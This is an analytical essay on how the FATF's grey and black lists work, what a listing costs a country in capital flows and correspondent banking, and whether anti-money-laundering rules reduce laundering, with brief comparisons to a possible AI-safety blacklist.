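The FATF's behaviour after 2002 also fits this view better than Hülsse's. It stopped adding names but kept up the pressure on those already listed, and it imposed countermeasures on Ukraine and Myanmar after agreeing to the pause. By 2010 it was publishing lists again, at the G20's request. The new process answered some of the old complaints, because it drew on the same evaluations that members undergo and could apply to members too. The FATF seems to have concluded that it needed both the threat of listing and a fairer procedure for using it.

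The timing of the laws is good evidence that outside pressure caused them, but not that the FATF's list was the only cause. A few days after the FATF published its first 15 names, the OECD named 35 tax havens. Ten jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, were on both lists. The Bahamian government was therefore trying to satisfy two bodies at once, both backed by many of the same rich countries.

The laws are much weaker evidence that laundering became harder. The first Philippine act required banks to report only transactions above four million pesos, then nearly $80,000. A launderer could easily keep transactions below that. Congress had met the deadline with this weak law, and it lowered the threshold to 500,000 pesos in March 2003 only after a second threat.

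Removal from the list is somewhat better evidence, because the FATF also asked for signs that a country was using its laws. The Cook Islands passed a law against money laundering in 2000 but stayed on the list until 2005. However, the FATF mostly looked at activity, and it was judging its own campaign. It did not yet grade effectiveness, so nobody can compare how well these systems worked before and after the listing.

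Hülsse's stronger claim, that only legitimate rules can be effective, therefore hasn't been properly tested. If it is right, countries that accepted the rules willingly should enforce them better than countries the FATF forced to adopt them. Some probably do. But Singapore joined the FATF in 1992, helped to make the rules, and still got only a moderate grade for prosecuting launderers in 2026. Poor enforcement is common even where a government accepts the FATF's authority, and investigations are slow and expensive whatever officials think of the FATF. A blacklist for AI safety might similarly get laws passed within months, but governments would still have to find and pay people able to inspect developers.

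Several of the 23 were later listed again. Panama, Nigeria and the Philippines have all spent time on the grey list, and Myanmar, the last to leave the old blacklist, is on the current blacklist. The FATF has raised its standards considerably since 2006, so these later listings do not prove that the earlier reforms were empty.

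## How the grey list and black list work today

The FATF updates two public lists after each plenary. The grey list, officially "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring", had 18 jurisdictions on it after the October 2026 meeting. The black list, officially "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action", had three: Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The listing process for both starts with mutual evaluations, and a country joins the grey list only after its government promises to carry out a plan of reforms.

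### Which ratings lead to a review

Countries with very poor evaluations go to the International Co-operation Review Group, a committee of officials from the FATF's members, the regional bodies and observers such as the World Bank. Any one of these results is enough to send a country there:

- "non-compliant" or "partially compliant" on at least 15 of the 40 Recommendations (the limit used to be 20)
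- either of those grades on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious-transaction reports
- "low" on at least six of the 11 Immediate Outcomes
- "low" on at least two outcomes, and "low" or "moderate" on at least nine altogether.

A member or regional body can also nominate a country whatever its ratings, as the United States did with Pakistan.

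Singapore's 2026 grades included no "low" and were far from these limits. The limits depend on how many parts of a country's system are weak, regardless of how much harm each weakness does. A rich country with mostly good laws can therefore leave one large gap, such as anonymous companies, open for years without risking a listing.

FATF members considered closing this loophole during the strategic review that began in 2019. Under one proposal, a single "low" outcome would have triggered a review, and a country that didn't fix the problem within a year could have gone on the grey list. At first, the rule would have applied only to FATF members. It would have caught the United States in 2016 over hidden company ownership, as well as Canada, Austria, China and Saudi Arabia.

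Britain and several regional bodies supported the idea. Giles Thomson, who then led the British delegation and is now the FATF's president, had complained in public that the FATF had no real leverage over large countries with major problems in one or two areas. But other members blocked the proposal, which takes only three or four objectors under the consensus rule. Members also refused to add the two Recommendations on company and trust ownership to the core six. Some delegations argued, reasonably, that a longer list would make each core standard count for less. One person familiar with the talks thought the countries opposing the single-"low" rule were protecting themselves.

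Of the 65 jurisdictions that spent time on either list between 2010 and 2020, none were in the G7 and only two, Argentina and Turkey, were in the G20. Rich countries tend to have better laws and more investigators, so some of this imbalance is deserved. The rest comes from thresholds that the richest countries helped to set. A similar list for AI would have a worse version of this problem, because the few countries with frontier developers would probably have to agree to the thresholds.

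### The 2024 selection rules

The FATF does not review every country whose ratings are bad enough. It used to take up only those with at least $5 billion in financial-sector assets. New rules, which the FATF (2024) announced on 17 October of that year, give priority to a country with bad enough ratings if it meets one of three conditions:

- it is an FATF member
- the World Bank classes it as high-income, and it has more than two banks
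- its financial sector has assets above $10 billion, as measured by broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits).

The FATF exempts the United Nations' "least developed countries" unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk. Those it does not exempt can get two years to improve before a possible listing, instead of the usual one year.

On average, these countries' ratings are easily bad enough for a review. The Tribune reported that Thomson said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in least developed countries were rated "low". That is about nine of the 11 outcomes for an average country, and six are enough to meet the rating threshold for a review. The FATF expects the new rules to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round, and it has since agreed to introduce tailored assessments for them.

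The 2024 rules ease the pressure on small, poor countries but add little on large, rich ones, which still have to meet the same rating thresholds before the FATF gives them priority. The rules have also had little time to change the list. The FATF said the new criteria would apply only from the next round of evaluations, and all four countries that joined the list in 2026 had evaluations from 2024.

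### From evaluation to listing

Once a country qualifies for review, it has an observation period, normally a year, to deal with its worst problems. It works with one of four regional "joint groups" of officials from the FATF and the regional bodies. These groups meet the countries under review three times a year. A country now gets a roadmap of required reforms with its evaluation, so it can start at once rather than waiting until the end of the observation period for the list, as it did previously.

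At the end of the period, the joint group reports on what the country has done. If the country has not done enough, the group drafts an action plan in consultation with it, according to an FATF explainer. The government then makes a "high-level political commitment" to complete the plan by set deadlines, and the plenary puts the country on the grey list.

The FATF added four countries to the grey list in 2026, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February and Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq in June, each 17 to 20 months after its evaluation. Their action plans vary a lot in size. The FATF (2026) acknowledged that Kuwait had made significant progress on the "vast majority" of its recommended actions, and gave it only three tasks: to get estate agents and dealers in precious metals to report suspicions, to make its ownership register accurate, and to pursue more laundering cases involving cash carried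 across the border. Iraq has nine tasks. The FATF had released it from monitoring eight years before this listing, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*.

### Côte d'Ivoire's two years

Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list on 25 October 2024. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF outcomes of plenary on 23-25 October 2024* (2024) records that Algeria, Angola and Lebanon joined at the same meeting. The Ivorian government agreed to improve its bank supervision, investigations and enforcement, and had to report its progress regularly to the joint group for its region.

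On 19 June 2026, at the fifth plenary after the listing, the FATF decided that Côte d'Ivoire had "substantially completed" its plan. It credited the country with six reforms, including better checks on who owns companies, penalties for firms that break the ownership rules, more cooperation with foreign investigators, and a sustained increase in money-laundering and terrorist-financing cases.

That decision cleared the way for an on-site visit but did not yet take Côte d'Ivoire off the list. During such a visit, experts check that the country has begun to apply its reforms, that it is likely to keep them up, and that its government still supports them. The visit was successful, and the plenary removed Côte d'Ivoire on 30 October 2026. allAfrica (2026) cautions that the removal does not guarantee cheaper borrowing or more foreign investment.

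The visit is a useful safeguard because a team that inspects how a law works in practice has a better chance of noticing when launderers can easily avoid it, as most could with the law the Philippines passed to meet a deadline in 2001. But much of the evidence is still a count of activity, and a government that knows the FATF wants more laundering investigations can open more of them.

### Vietnam and the others that stay

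Six of the 24 jurisdictions on the grey list at some point in 2026 left it that year: Algeria, Namibia, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. They stayed for about two and a half years on average, counting from the month of each government's commitment, which the FATF publishes in its statements. Algeria was the quickest to leave, at 20 months, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was the slowest, at four years.

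The average covers only countries that have left the list, so it understates how long a newly listed country can expect to stay. Some of the 18 countries still on the list have been there far longer.

| Committed to a plan | Still on the grey list after October 2026 |
|---|---|
| February 2010 | Syria, Yemen |
| June 2021 | Haiti, South Sudan |
| June 2023 | Cameroon, Vietnam |
| February 2024 | Kenya |
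| June 2024 | Venezuela |
| October 2024 | Angola, Lebanon |
| February 2025 | Laos, Nepal |
| June 2025 | Bolivia, British Virgin Islands |
| February 2026 | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea |
| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq |

Syria and Yemen completed their action plans on paper in 2014, but the FATF cannot remove a country from the grey list without an on-site visit. War has prevented those visits, so both countries have stayed on the list for 12 more years.

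All the deadlines in Vietnam's FATF action plan expired in May 2025. A year later, ten items were still outstanding, including basic legal fixes to its money-laundering offence and its rules on customer checks. On 26 June 2026, a week after the FATF "strongly" urged Vietnam to move faster, the government adopted a national plan to meet its commitments, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Vietnam adopts action plan to combat money laundering, terrorist financing* (2026).

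In October the FATF expressed "significant concern" about the pace of Vietnam's progress, and it will consider "next steps" if Vietnam makes no tangible improvements by February 2027. It has not announced what those steps would be, though the black list is the obvious possibility. The FATF had released Vietnam from an earlier period of monitoring in February 2014, when it had only just begun to grade effectiveness, so Vietnam may have kept its earlier reforms and still failed a harder test.

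The FATF does not treat all countries that miss their deadlines alike. Cameroon, Haiti and South Sudan have also missed all of theirs, but in June 2026 the FATF merely encouraged them to continue, even though it described South Sudan's progress over five years as "limited". It probably expects more of Vietnam because Vietnam has a functioning state and a much larger economy. That is reasonable, but it means that a missed deadline does not by itself lead to a penalty.

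Deadlines for countries on the black list can also slip. In February 2026 the FATF warned that it would consider countermeasures against Myanmar if the country made no further progress by June, according to a notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026). The FATF imposed no countermeasures in June, and by October it had moved the deadline to February 2027.

### What the FATF asks of other countries

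The FATF asks governments and banks to take its findings on a grey-listed country into account when they analyse their own risks, but it does not ask them to take any specific measure against the country. It states that it does not call for enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks on customers and closer monitoring of their transactions. It does not intend its standards to lead banks to cut off whole classes of customers, and it wants aid, charitable work and the money migrants send home to continue.

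For countries on the black list, the FATF calls for enhanced due diligence in every case and for countermeasures in the worst ones. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, sets out the current demands:

| Country | What the FATF wants other countries to do |
|---|---|
| North Korea | End correspondent relationships with its banks, close their branches and subsidiaries, and limit business with North Koreans |
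| Iran | Apply effective countermeasures, such as restricting branches and offices of Iranian financial institutions |
| Myanmar | Apply enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk |

Governments differ in the legal requirements they attach to the FATF's lists. In the United States, a grey-listing does not by itself require banks to apply enhanced checks to every customer connected with the listed country (National Law Review, 2026). American sanctions on Iranian and North Korean banks are separate from the FATF's lists.

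The European Union is stricter. It keeps its own list of high-risk countries and requires European banks to apply enhanced checks to transactions involving them. Côte d'Ivoire, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were still on that list in mid-November 2026, more than two weeks after the FATF removed them from its grey list, according to *FATF виключила Монако та ще три країни із «сірого списку»* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian financial news site Мінфін. An Ivorian exporter paid through a bank in Paris would have faced the extra checks until the EU revised its list.

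## What a listing costs a country

Less foreign money usually flows into a country after it is grey-listed, even though the FATF doesn't ask anyone to withdraw money. Some researchers have found no consistent effect, while one widely discussed estimate is that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of a quarter's GDP. The most thorough recent study puts the fall at around 2%.

### From a public statement to a closed account

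Large banks give every country a risk score and build the scores into the software that screens their payments. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, banks typically update these scores only when the FATF publishes its statement. A transfer that would have gone through automatically the day before may then have to wait for a compliance officer to review it, which makes the payment slower and more expensive even though it isn't banned.

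Regulators add to the pressure. After the October 2026 plenary, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network alerted American banks to the updated lists, the National Law Review reports. The agency reminds banks of their existing duties on correspondent accounts and cautions them against cutting off customers indiscriminately. The European Union goes further by requiring extra checks for the countries on its own list. In either place, a bank that ignored a listing would struggle to defend itself if a customer in that country turned out to be a launderer.

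US regulators imposed $15 billion in fines in money-laundering and related cases in 2014, according to *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016). More than half of that was a single $8.9 billion fine on the French bank BNP Paribas for violating sanctions on Iran.

Collin and colleagues describe how a bank weighs the risk of such penalties against the cost of checking its customers. When a listing raises that risk, the bank has to spend more on checks to bring it back down to its earlier level.

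For a small account, the extra checks can cost more than the account earns. One bank in the UK said that enhanced checks could add between £7,000 and £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account that normally costs no more than £2,400 to maintain. Suppose an account costs £2,400 to maintain and earns £10,000 in fees. Before the listing, the bank makes £7,600 on it. Afterwards, it makes £600 at the lower estimate and loses £12,400 at the higher one.

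Many banks respond by de-risking, which means ending relations with whole classes of customers or countries instead of managing the risk of each. This saves them the cost of finding out which customers are honest. In a 2014 survey of 298 banks by the International Chamber of Commerce, 31% said they had ended relationships because compliance was becoming more expensive. But compliance costs come from many rules besides the FATF's lists, and a bank may blame regulation when it closes an account that was never very profitable.

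Between 2012 and 2015, a country that lost 1% of its foreign correspondent banks typically also had 0.8% fewer cross-border payments, with a total value 1.3% lower. These figures do not show whether the loss of banks or the fall in payments came first, since banks also close accounts that customers have stopped using.

### Morse's theory of market enforcement

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that an international organisation can change national policy by publishing ratings that banks and investors use. For this to work, she argues, the organisation must be a credible judge of what governments do, and the countries it rates must be competing for capital.

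A public list also affects what investors expect other investors to do. A fund manager may think a listed country's banks are sound and still sell its bonds because she expects others to sell. She would have less reason to sell if the FATF sent its criticisms privately to each bank.

Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, adds a domestic step. As foreign banks withdraw credit and services, banks in the listed country press their government for stronger rules. Banks would normally resist rules that raise their costs, but stricter customer checks cost them less than losing access to dollars. The government then faces the same demand from the FATF and from one of its most powerful industries.

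Morse's 2019 article also reports that listed states made terrorist financing a crime faster than other states did. This is good evidence that listing changes laws, but weaker evidence that market pressure is the reason, because a listed government also has to report to the FATF several times a year. Officials might pass the law to end that scrutiny even if no investor had noticed the listing. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look at how listing affected flows of money.

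### When reform is worth it for a government

If market enforcement works as Morse describes, a government will comply when the loss it expects from a listing is greater than the net cost of reform:

*p × L > C − B*

Here *p* is the chance that the FATF lists the country if it does not reform, and *L* is the country's loss if it is listed. *C* is what the reform costs, including any business it drives away, and *B* is what the country gains from the reform apart from avoiding the list.

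The table works this out for two imaginary countries, using invented numbers. The first has ordinary exporters and banks, and the second earns its income by selling anonymous companies.

| | Exporter | Secrecy haven |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listing without reform (*p*) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss if listed (*L*) | $150 million | $150 million |
| **Expected loss (*p × L*)** | **$120 million** | **$120 million** |
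| Cost of reform (*C*) | $90 million | $250 million |
| Other gains from reform (*B*) | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Net cost of reform (*C − B*)** | **$70 million** | **$230 million** |
| Decision | Reform | Refuse |

Both countries face the same threat, but only the exporter gives in. Similarly, Ukraine soon gave in under the first blacklist, while Nauru held out.

The exporter's decision depends heavily on how strongly banks react. If a listing would cost it only $60 million, the expected loss falls to $48 million and reform no longer pays. But the government has to decide before it knows the true cost, so an exaggerated estimate can produce as much reform as an accurate one. It also has to consider that it might end up on the black list, which U4 describes as the most severe consequence of a grey-listing.

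The gains from reform are uncertain too. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, examines what happened after FATF evaluations, whether or not a listing followed. It finds that stronger anti-money-laundering policies raised foreign direct investment by 8% but reduced trade between pairs of countries by 4%, mostly in categories of goods that launderers often use to move money. Reform could therefore attract investors while hurting some exporters and importers.

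A government can also try to lower *C* by passing a law without enforcing it, which will remain tempting as long as the FATF has trouble measuring results.

### Fewer incoming payments

Collin and colleagues had unusually direct evidence of what banks do. SWIFT gave them monthly counts of the messages banks send when one customer pays another across a border, covering about 225 countries and territories from January 2004 to August 2014. They compared each country's payments while it was on the list with its payments at other times, after allowing for worldwide month-to-month changes and each country's own trend.

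Grey-listing reduced the number of payments a country received by 7–10% but had no consistent effect on the number it sent. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that both would fall. If foreign banks were mainly closing correspondent accounts, payments in both directions should have fallen. The result suggests instead that banks were refusing or discouraging particular kinds of payments to listed countries, such as payments for exports.

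The severity of the FATF's wording made little difference to payments. In the mildest category, the FATF only asked other countries to consider its information about the listed country, and incoming payments fell by about 8%. In the next category, it warned of risks, and US guidance told banks to make enhanced checks. Payments there fell by about 11%, but the difference could be due to chance. Banks seem to have reacted to the listing itself and largely ignored what the FATF asked for. Its assurances that a grey-listing does not call for extra checks may therefore do little to protect listed countries.

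The reaction was also slow. The clearest falls came a year or more after the listing, perhaps because banks review their correspondent accounts only from time to time.

Collin and colleagues found that the fall in payments to listed countries came from countries with weaker controls, where banks may lack the staff and software to check a risky customer cheaply. They found no fall in payments from the United States or from FATF members as a group, although they had expected banks in the United States and other countries with strict enforcement to cut back most. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the usual account of de-risking. However, payments did fall from countries whose large banks have branches in the United States, and American regulators can reach those banks.

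Banks under strict regulators may charge more for risky payments instead of refusing them. In *Clean Money, High Costs?*, a Federal Reserve paper on the price of cross-border payments, Stebunovs (2025) finds that money-laundering risk raises costs more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. A New York bank might keep serving a listed country at a higher price, while a bank with a small compliance department might stop. This is one possible reading, which neither study tested.

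SWIFT's counts show how many payments banks made but not how much money they moved. A country could lose thousands of small transfers and very little capital, or the reverse.

### Less foreign capital

Kida and Paetzold (2021) measured capital flows directly in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017, mainly from emerging and developing economies. Their main estimates cover 81 countries, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed.

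The effect of a listing is hard to measure because listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment. A government with weak financial supervision may also have high debts and a falling currency. Researchers have to control for such differences, but there are far more possible control variables than a normal regression can handle. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidates, including interest rates, commodity prices, credit ratings and combinations of these.

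They chose the control variables with a machine-learning method called double-selection lasso. A lasso is a regression with a penalty for complexity, which forces the coefficients of unhelpful variables to zero. They ran it once to find the variables that best predict capital inflows and again to find those that best predict a listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing, with every variable from either set as a control. The second search reduces the risk of omitting a variable that is closely tied to listing but only modestly related to inflows, an omission that would bias the result.

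Capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP around a listing (95% confidence interval: 4.6% to 10.5%). Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% to 4% of GDP. During the global financial crisis, only about a quarter of the developing countries in the sample had a larger quarterly drop.

The 7.6% is the fall in the money foreigners bring in, measured as a share of quarterly GDP. A country's output may fall by much less. A country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, would receive $760 million less foreign capital in a quarter. That is 1.9% of its annual GDP if the fall lasts one quarter, and 7.6% only if it lasts a full year. Kida and Paetzold also tracked flows quarter by quarter, without the full set of controls, and found that inflows dropped sharply at the listing and then recovered, with large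 swings.

Lagarda and Verastegui had seven more years of data and more listings. Their sample covered 86 countries, 45 of which had been listed. They repeated the lasso method and added two others. One uses random forests, which can find complicated relationships between the controls and the outcome. It estimated that capital inflows fell by 2.3% of quarterly GDP and incoming bank transfers by 1.8%. Capital outflows rose by 1.8%.

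Their last method compares each country with itself just before and just after the FATF publishes its decision. Interest rates and the quality of government seldom change much in one quarter, so a sudden drop at that point probably comes from the listing. Capital inflows fell by 1.4% of quarterly GDP and bank transfers by 1.25%. The researchers also reran the analysis 500 times with the listings assigned to other FATF announcement dates. The drops were then close to zero, so the FATF's calendar does not explain the drops after the real listings.

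Lagarda and Verastegui put the total annual cost at about 1% of GDP, counting both lower inflows and higher outflows. Their conversion from quarterly to annual figures amounts roughly to dividing by four, which is right if the effect lasts a single quarter. If it lasts longer, the annual cost is higher.

Capital inflows after a listing fell by 2.5% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies but by 1.2% in advanced ones. They also fell more in countries that trade a lot or allow capital to move freely. This fits Morse's condition that countries must be competing for capital. The grey list therefore puts somewhat more pressure on countries that rely on foreign finance than on rich ones. That would be a serious weakness in a similar list for AI, whose most important targets would include some of the world's richest countries.

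A country that comes off the list regains only 40% to 70% of the inflows it lost when it was listed. A correspondent bank that has closed an account has to repeat its checks before it can open a new one, and it has no deadline for doing so. The National Law Review advises American banks to reassess a country after its removal, but not to lower its risk rating automatically. If a government reforms only after a listing, the country's inflows may therefore remain lower long after it has completed its action plan.

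Both studies measure only money that moves through official channels. Some of the missing inflows may have arrived through informal transfer networks or as cryptocurrency. Kida and Paetzold looked for such money in the unexplained part of countries' balance-of-payments accounts and found a slight increase around listings, much too small to account for the whole fall in inflows. If some of the money moves to channels that banks and regulators cannot monitor, the listing costs the country less, but it also makes laundering there harder to detect.

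### Why the estimates differ

Several earlier studies found much less. Kida and Paetzold summarise work by Kudrle (2009), Farias and de Almeida (2014), and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016), along with Morse's own estimate for bank lending.

| Study | Countries | Period | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens | 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
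| Farias and de Almeida | 36 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 7 listed | 2000–2006 | Foreign direct investment down 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126, 29 listed | 2000–2015 | Bank outflows up about 23% a year, no effect on inflows |
| Morse | 39, 10 listed | 2010–2015 | Bank inflows down 15–16% |
| Collin and colleagues | About 225 | 2004–2014 | Payments received down 7–10% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81, 28 listed | 2000–2017 | Capital inflows down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
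| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, 45 listed | 2000–2024 | Capital inflows down 2.3% of quarterly GDP |

Some of these numbers measure different things. Morse's 15–16% is a change in bank lending, which in many countries is small compared with GDP, so it could be consistent with any of the estimates for total capital. The studies also cover different periods. Collin and colleagues point out that Kudrle studied a period when regulators imposed much smaller fines, and banks had less to fear from dealing with a listed country.

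A country's evaluation becomes public a year or more before a listing, so investors can anticipate it. If they leave early, capital flows are already low when the FATF makes its announcement, and a simple before-and-after comparison understates the loss. Lagarda and Verastegui found that bank transfers fell by 1.55% of quarterly GDP measured from the first public announcement, compared with 1.25% measured from the formal listing. Kida and Paetzold saw capital leaving a few quarters before a listing.

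Researchers can allow for this by counting several quarters on either side of the listing. When Kida and Paetzold widened their window from one quarter on each side to four, their estimate rose from 4.8% to 8.2% of GDP. The wider window may have included more of the early departures, but it may also have included the effects of wars, debt crises and changes of government that had little to do with the FATF.

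Other crises tend to make the effect of a listing look larger than it is. Countries often fail their evaluations because their governments are in trouble, and investors would avoid many of those countries anyway. If sanctions or a banking crisis begins in the same quarter as the listing, even good controls may not separate their effects. The risk is greatest when there are few listings to study. Grey-listing accounts for only about 0.7% of the observations in Kida and Paetzold's data, so a few countries with unrelated problems could shift the result considerably.

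The choice of comparison countries also affects the estimated effect of a listing. Kudrle compared tax havens with other tax havens, which investors may have regarded as risky whether or not the FATF had named them. Comparing a listed country with stable, well-run ones will probably show a bigger gap, but some of it will have existed before the listing.

A likely reason the two capital-flow studies are so far apart is that Lagarda and Verastegui compared countries within the same quarter, while Kida and Paetzold allowed for differences between years and relied on their control variables to catch shocks within a year. The mix of countries does not explain the gap, because Lagarda and Verastegui got an estimate of only 2.5% when they looked at developing economies alone. The lower estimate deserves more weight because it rests on more listings, and because a somewhat smaller drop also appears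 when each country is compared only with itself.

*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a conference draft by Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), reports results that, like some earlier ones, cast doubt on whether markets enforce the list at all. The studies that find a large effect are hard to dismiss, but estimates vary enough with the sample and method that the doubt is reasonable. Governments may comply partly because they expect a loss that turns out to be modest, or because they dislike being on a public list with Syria and Yemen.

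## Whether the regime reduces money laundering

Supporters of the FATF's system claim that countries adopt its rules, that firms follow them, and that criminals launder less money as a result. Countries have largely adopted the rules, and many passed the necessary laws soon after being listed by the FATF or threatened with listing. But a law hinders a launderer only if a bank or lawyer turns him away or reports him, and he may still find another who will take his business without reporting him.

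### Asking 3,700 firms for an anonymous company

The best evidence on whether firms follow the rules concerns corporate service providers, which set up companies and sell them to customers. Many of these are shell companies, which exist only on paper. Zimmerman points out in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that a shell company can hold bank accounts and own property, and that many are legitimate. The FATF's standards require the provider to find out who the customer really is.

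Jason Sharman, who had earlier tried to buy anonymous companies himself, ran a much larger test with two other political scientists, Findley and Nielson. For *Global Shell Games*, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries, asking for companies that nobody could trace to their owners. The team and its research assistants posed as 21 fictitious customers, according to a 2014 Global Anticorruption Blog post, also titled *Global Shell Games*. Some customers looked harmless, while others had profiles that should have worried any provider because they suggested money laundering, official corruption or the financing of terrorism.

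The providers thought they were dealing with real customers. This makes the experiment more informative than a supervisor's inspection, which a firm can prepare for, or a mutual evaluation, in which officials may choose the firms that assessors meet.

Nearly half of the shell-company providers that answered did not ask for the identity documents the rules require, according to BYU News' *No ID needed to form a shell company, study finds*. A launderer refused by one firm would usually have had to write to only a few more to find one that did not ask.

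The researchers also reported in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014) that providers in tax havens obeyed the rules significantly more often than providers in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that firms in OECD countries also complied less than those in developing countries.

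One explanation is that the FATF's pressure worked where the FATF applied it. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Panama were on the first blacklist and had to change their laws within a year or so. The United States was never at risk of listing, and its weak rules on company ownership lasted well beyond the experiment. If this explanation is right, the result is some of the best evidence for the FATF, because it shows that listing changes what firms do as well as what the law requires. But providers in tax havens may be more careful for other reasons. They depend on foreign customers, so they deal with the rules every day, and a scandal could destroy their business. Although the experiment assigned emails to firms at random, countries were not blacklisted at random, so it cannot rule out these other reasons.

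The experiment was large, but its scope was narrow. The team asked providers for offers, so a provider that would have demanded a passport later may have counted as a failure. The owner of a new shell company normally also needs a bank account, and the bank is supposed to make its own checks. Banks do most of the work that the FATF's standards require, and nobody has tested them this way on a similar scale.

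### Where the trillion-dollar figures come from

Judging whether criminals launder less money than they used to requires knowing how much they launder. Launderers do not report these amounts, so researchers have to infer them from something they can observe.

The FATF made one of the first attempts to estimate the scale of money laundering. It estimated that people in the United States and Europe spent $124 billion a year on illegal drugs in the late 1980s, and that about $85 billion of this, or 0.5% of world GDP, was available for laundering. It then assumed that drugs brought in a quarter of all criminal income, so it multiplied by four and got 2% of world GDP. The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If the FATF had assumed that drugs brought in half of criminal income, it would have got 1%, and if it had assumed a tenth, 5%.

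From 1996 to 2000 the FATF held workshops and expert meetings to find a more scientific basis for its estimate, but failed for lack of data. A better-known estimate came from Michel Camdessus, the head of the International Monetary Fund, who told the FATF plenary in February 1998 that 2% to 5% of world GDP "would probably be a consensus range". Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a report for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, note that the range came with no supporting material showing how it was derived.

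They also reviewed the other methods that researchers have tried, and found a serious weakness in each.

| Method | What researchers look at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case files | Sums that launderers moved in cases the police solved | Solved cases may not be typical |
| Demand for cash | Banknotes in use beyond what lawful trade seems to need | Also picks up tax evasion and people hoarding dollars |
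| Trade prices | Goods that cross a border at unusually high or low prices | One version treats the top and bottom 5% of prices as suspicious, so it always flags 10% of trade |
| Latent-variable models | Supposed causes and symptoms of laundering, such as regulation and crime rates | Nobody can test whether the model measures laundering |
| Gravity models | Criminal income in each country, and how attractive other countries are to launderers | Results depend on assumptions that experts set by judgment |

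Pietschmann and Walker combined the existing estimates, and their best estimate of the world's criminal proceeds in 2009 was $2.1 trillion, or 3.6% of GDP (range 2.3% to 5.5%). They estimated that $1.6 trillion of this, or 2.7% of GDP (range 2.1% to 4%), was available for laundering. Criminals spend the rest on living costs or otherwise keep it out of the financial system.

These figures are averages of weak estimates, and they change a lot with the definition of crime. Laundering would come to around 5% of GDP or more if tax and customs offences were included, but about 1% if only cross-border organised crime, such as drug trafficking and counterfeiting, were counted. Peter Reuter, a crime economist who worked on the FATF's failed attempt, concluded that such numbers give at most an order of magnitude. He thought they were good enough to show that laundering deserves governments' attention,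 but they are too imprecise to show whether it rose or fell last year, or even over a decade.

The most frequently quoted estimate of money laundering can't show whether laundering has changed, because writers have kept repeating old dollar amounts. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), an article on the US Treasury's plans to overhaul its rules, attributes to the United Nations an estimate of $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. Those amounts are 2% to 5% of a world economy of $40 trillion, which is about what the world produced in 2003. The economy has since grown to more than $100 trillion, so the same percentages would now give more than $2 trillion to more than $5 trillion.

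Governments have somewhat better data on what they seize. Pietschmann and Walker cite US State Department figures showing that 38 countries seized about $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering in 2010 or the latest year available. North America accounted for more than 80% of it. The total was about 0.2% of the $1.6 trillion, though the true share was probably a little higher because many countries are missing from the data. Police seized a far larger share of drugs, including more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine.

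### Pol's arithmetic

Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, set such figures against the cost of the rules in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), whose subtitle asks whether the system is "the world's least effective policy experiment". His main calculation, which Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes, needs only three numbers. Criminals make about $3 trillion a year, the authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, and banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance:

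*$3 billion ÷ $3,000 billion = 0.1% of criminal funds intercepted*

*$300 billion ÷ $3 billion = $100 of compliance costs for every dollar intercepted*

Pol adds that businesses pay another $8 billion a year in penalties for breaking the rules. By these figures, authorities collect more in fines from businesses than they take from criminals.

Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings "cannot be definitive". His figure for interceptions looks too low. According to Global Financial Integrity (2021), an advocacy group in Washington, the United States alone confiscated $4.4 billion in 2014. Europol, the EU's police agency, puts the confiscation rate for criminal proceeds at about 2% (reported in Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?*, 2025), which is 20 times Pol's global rate.

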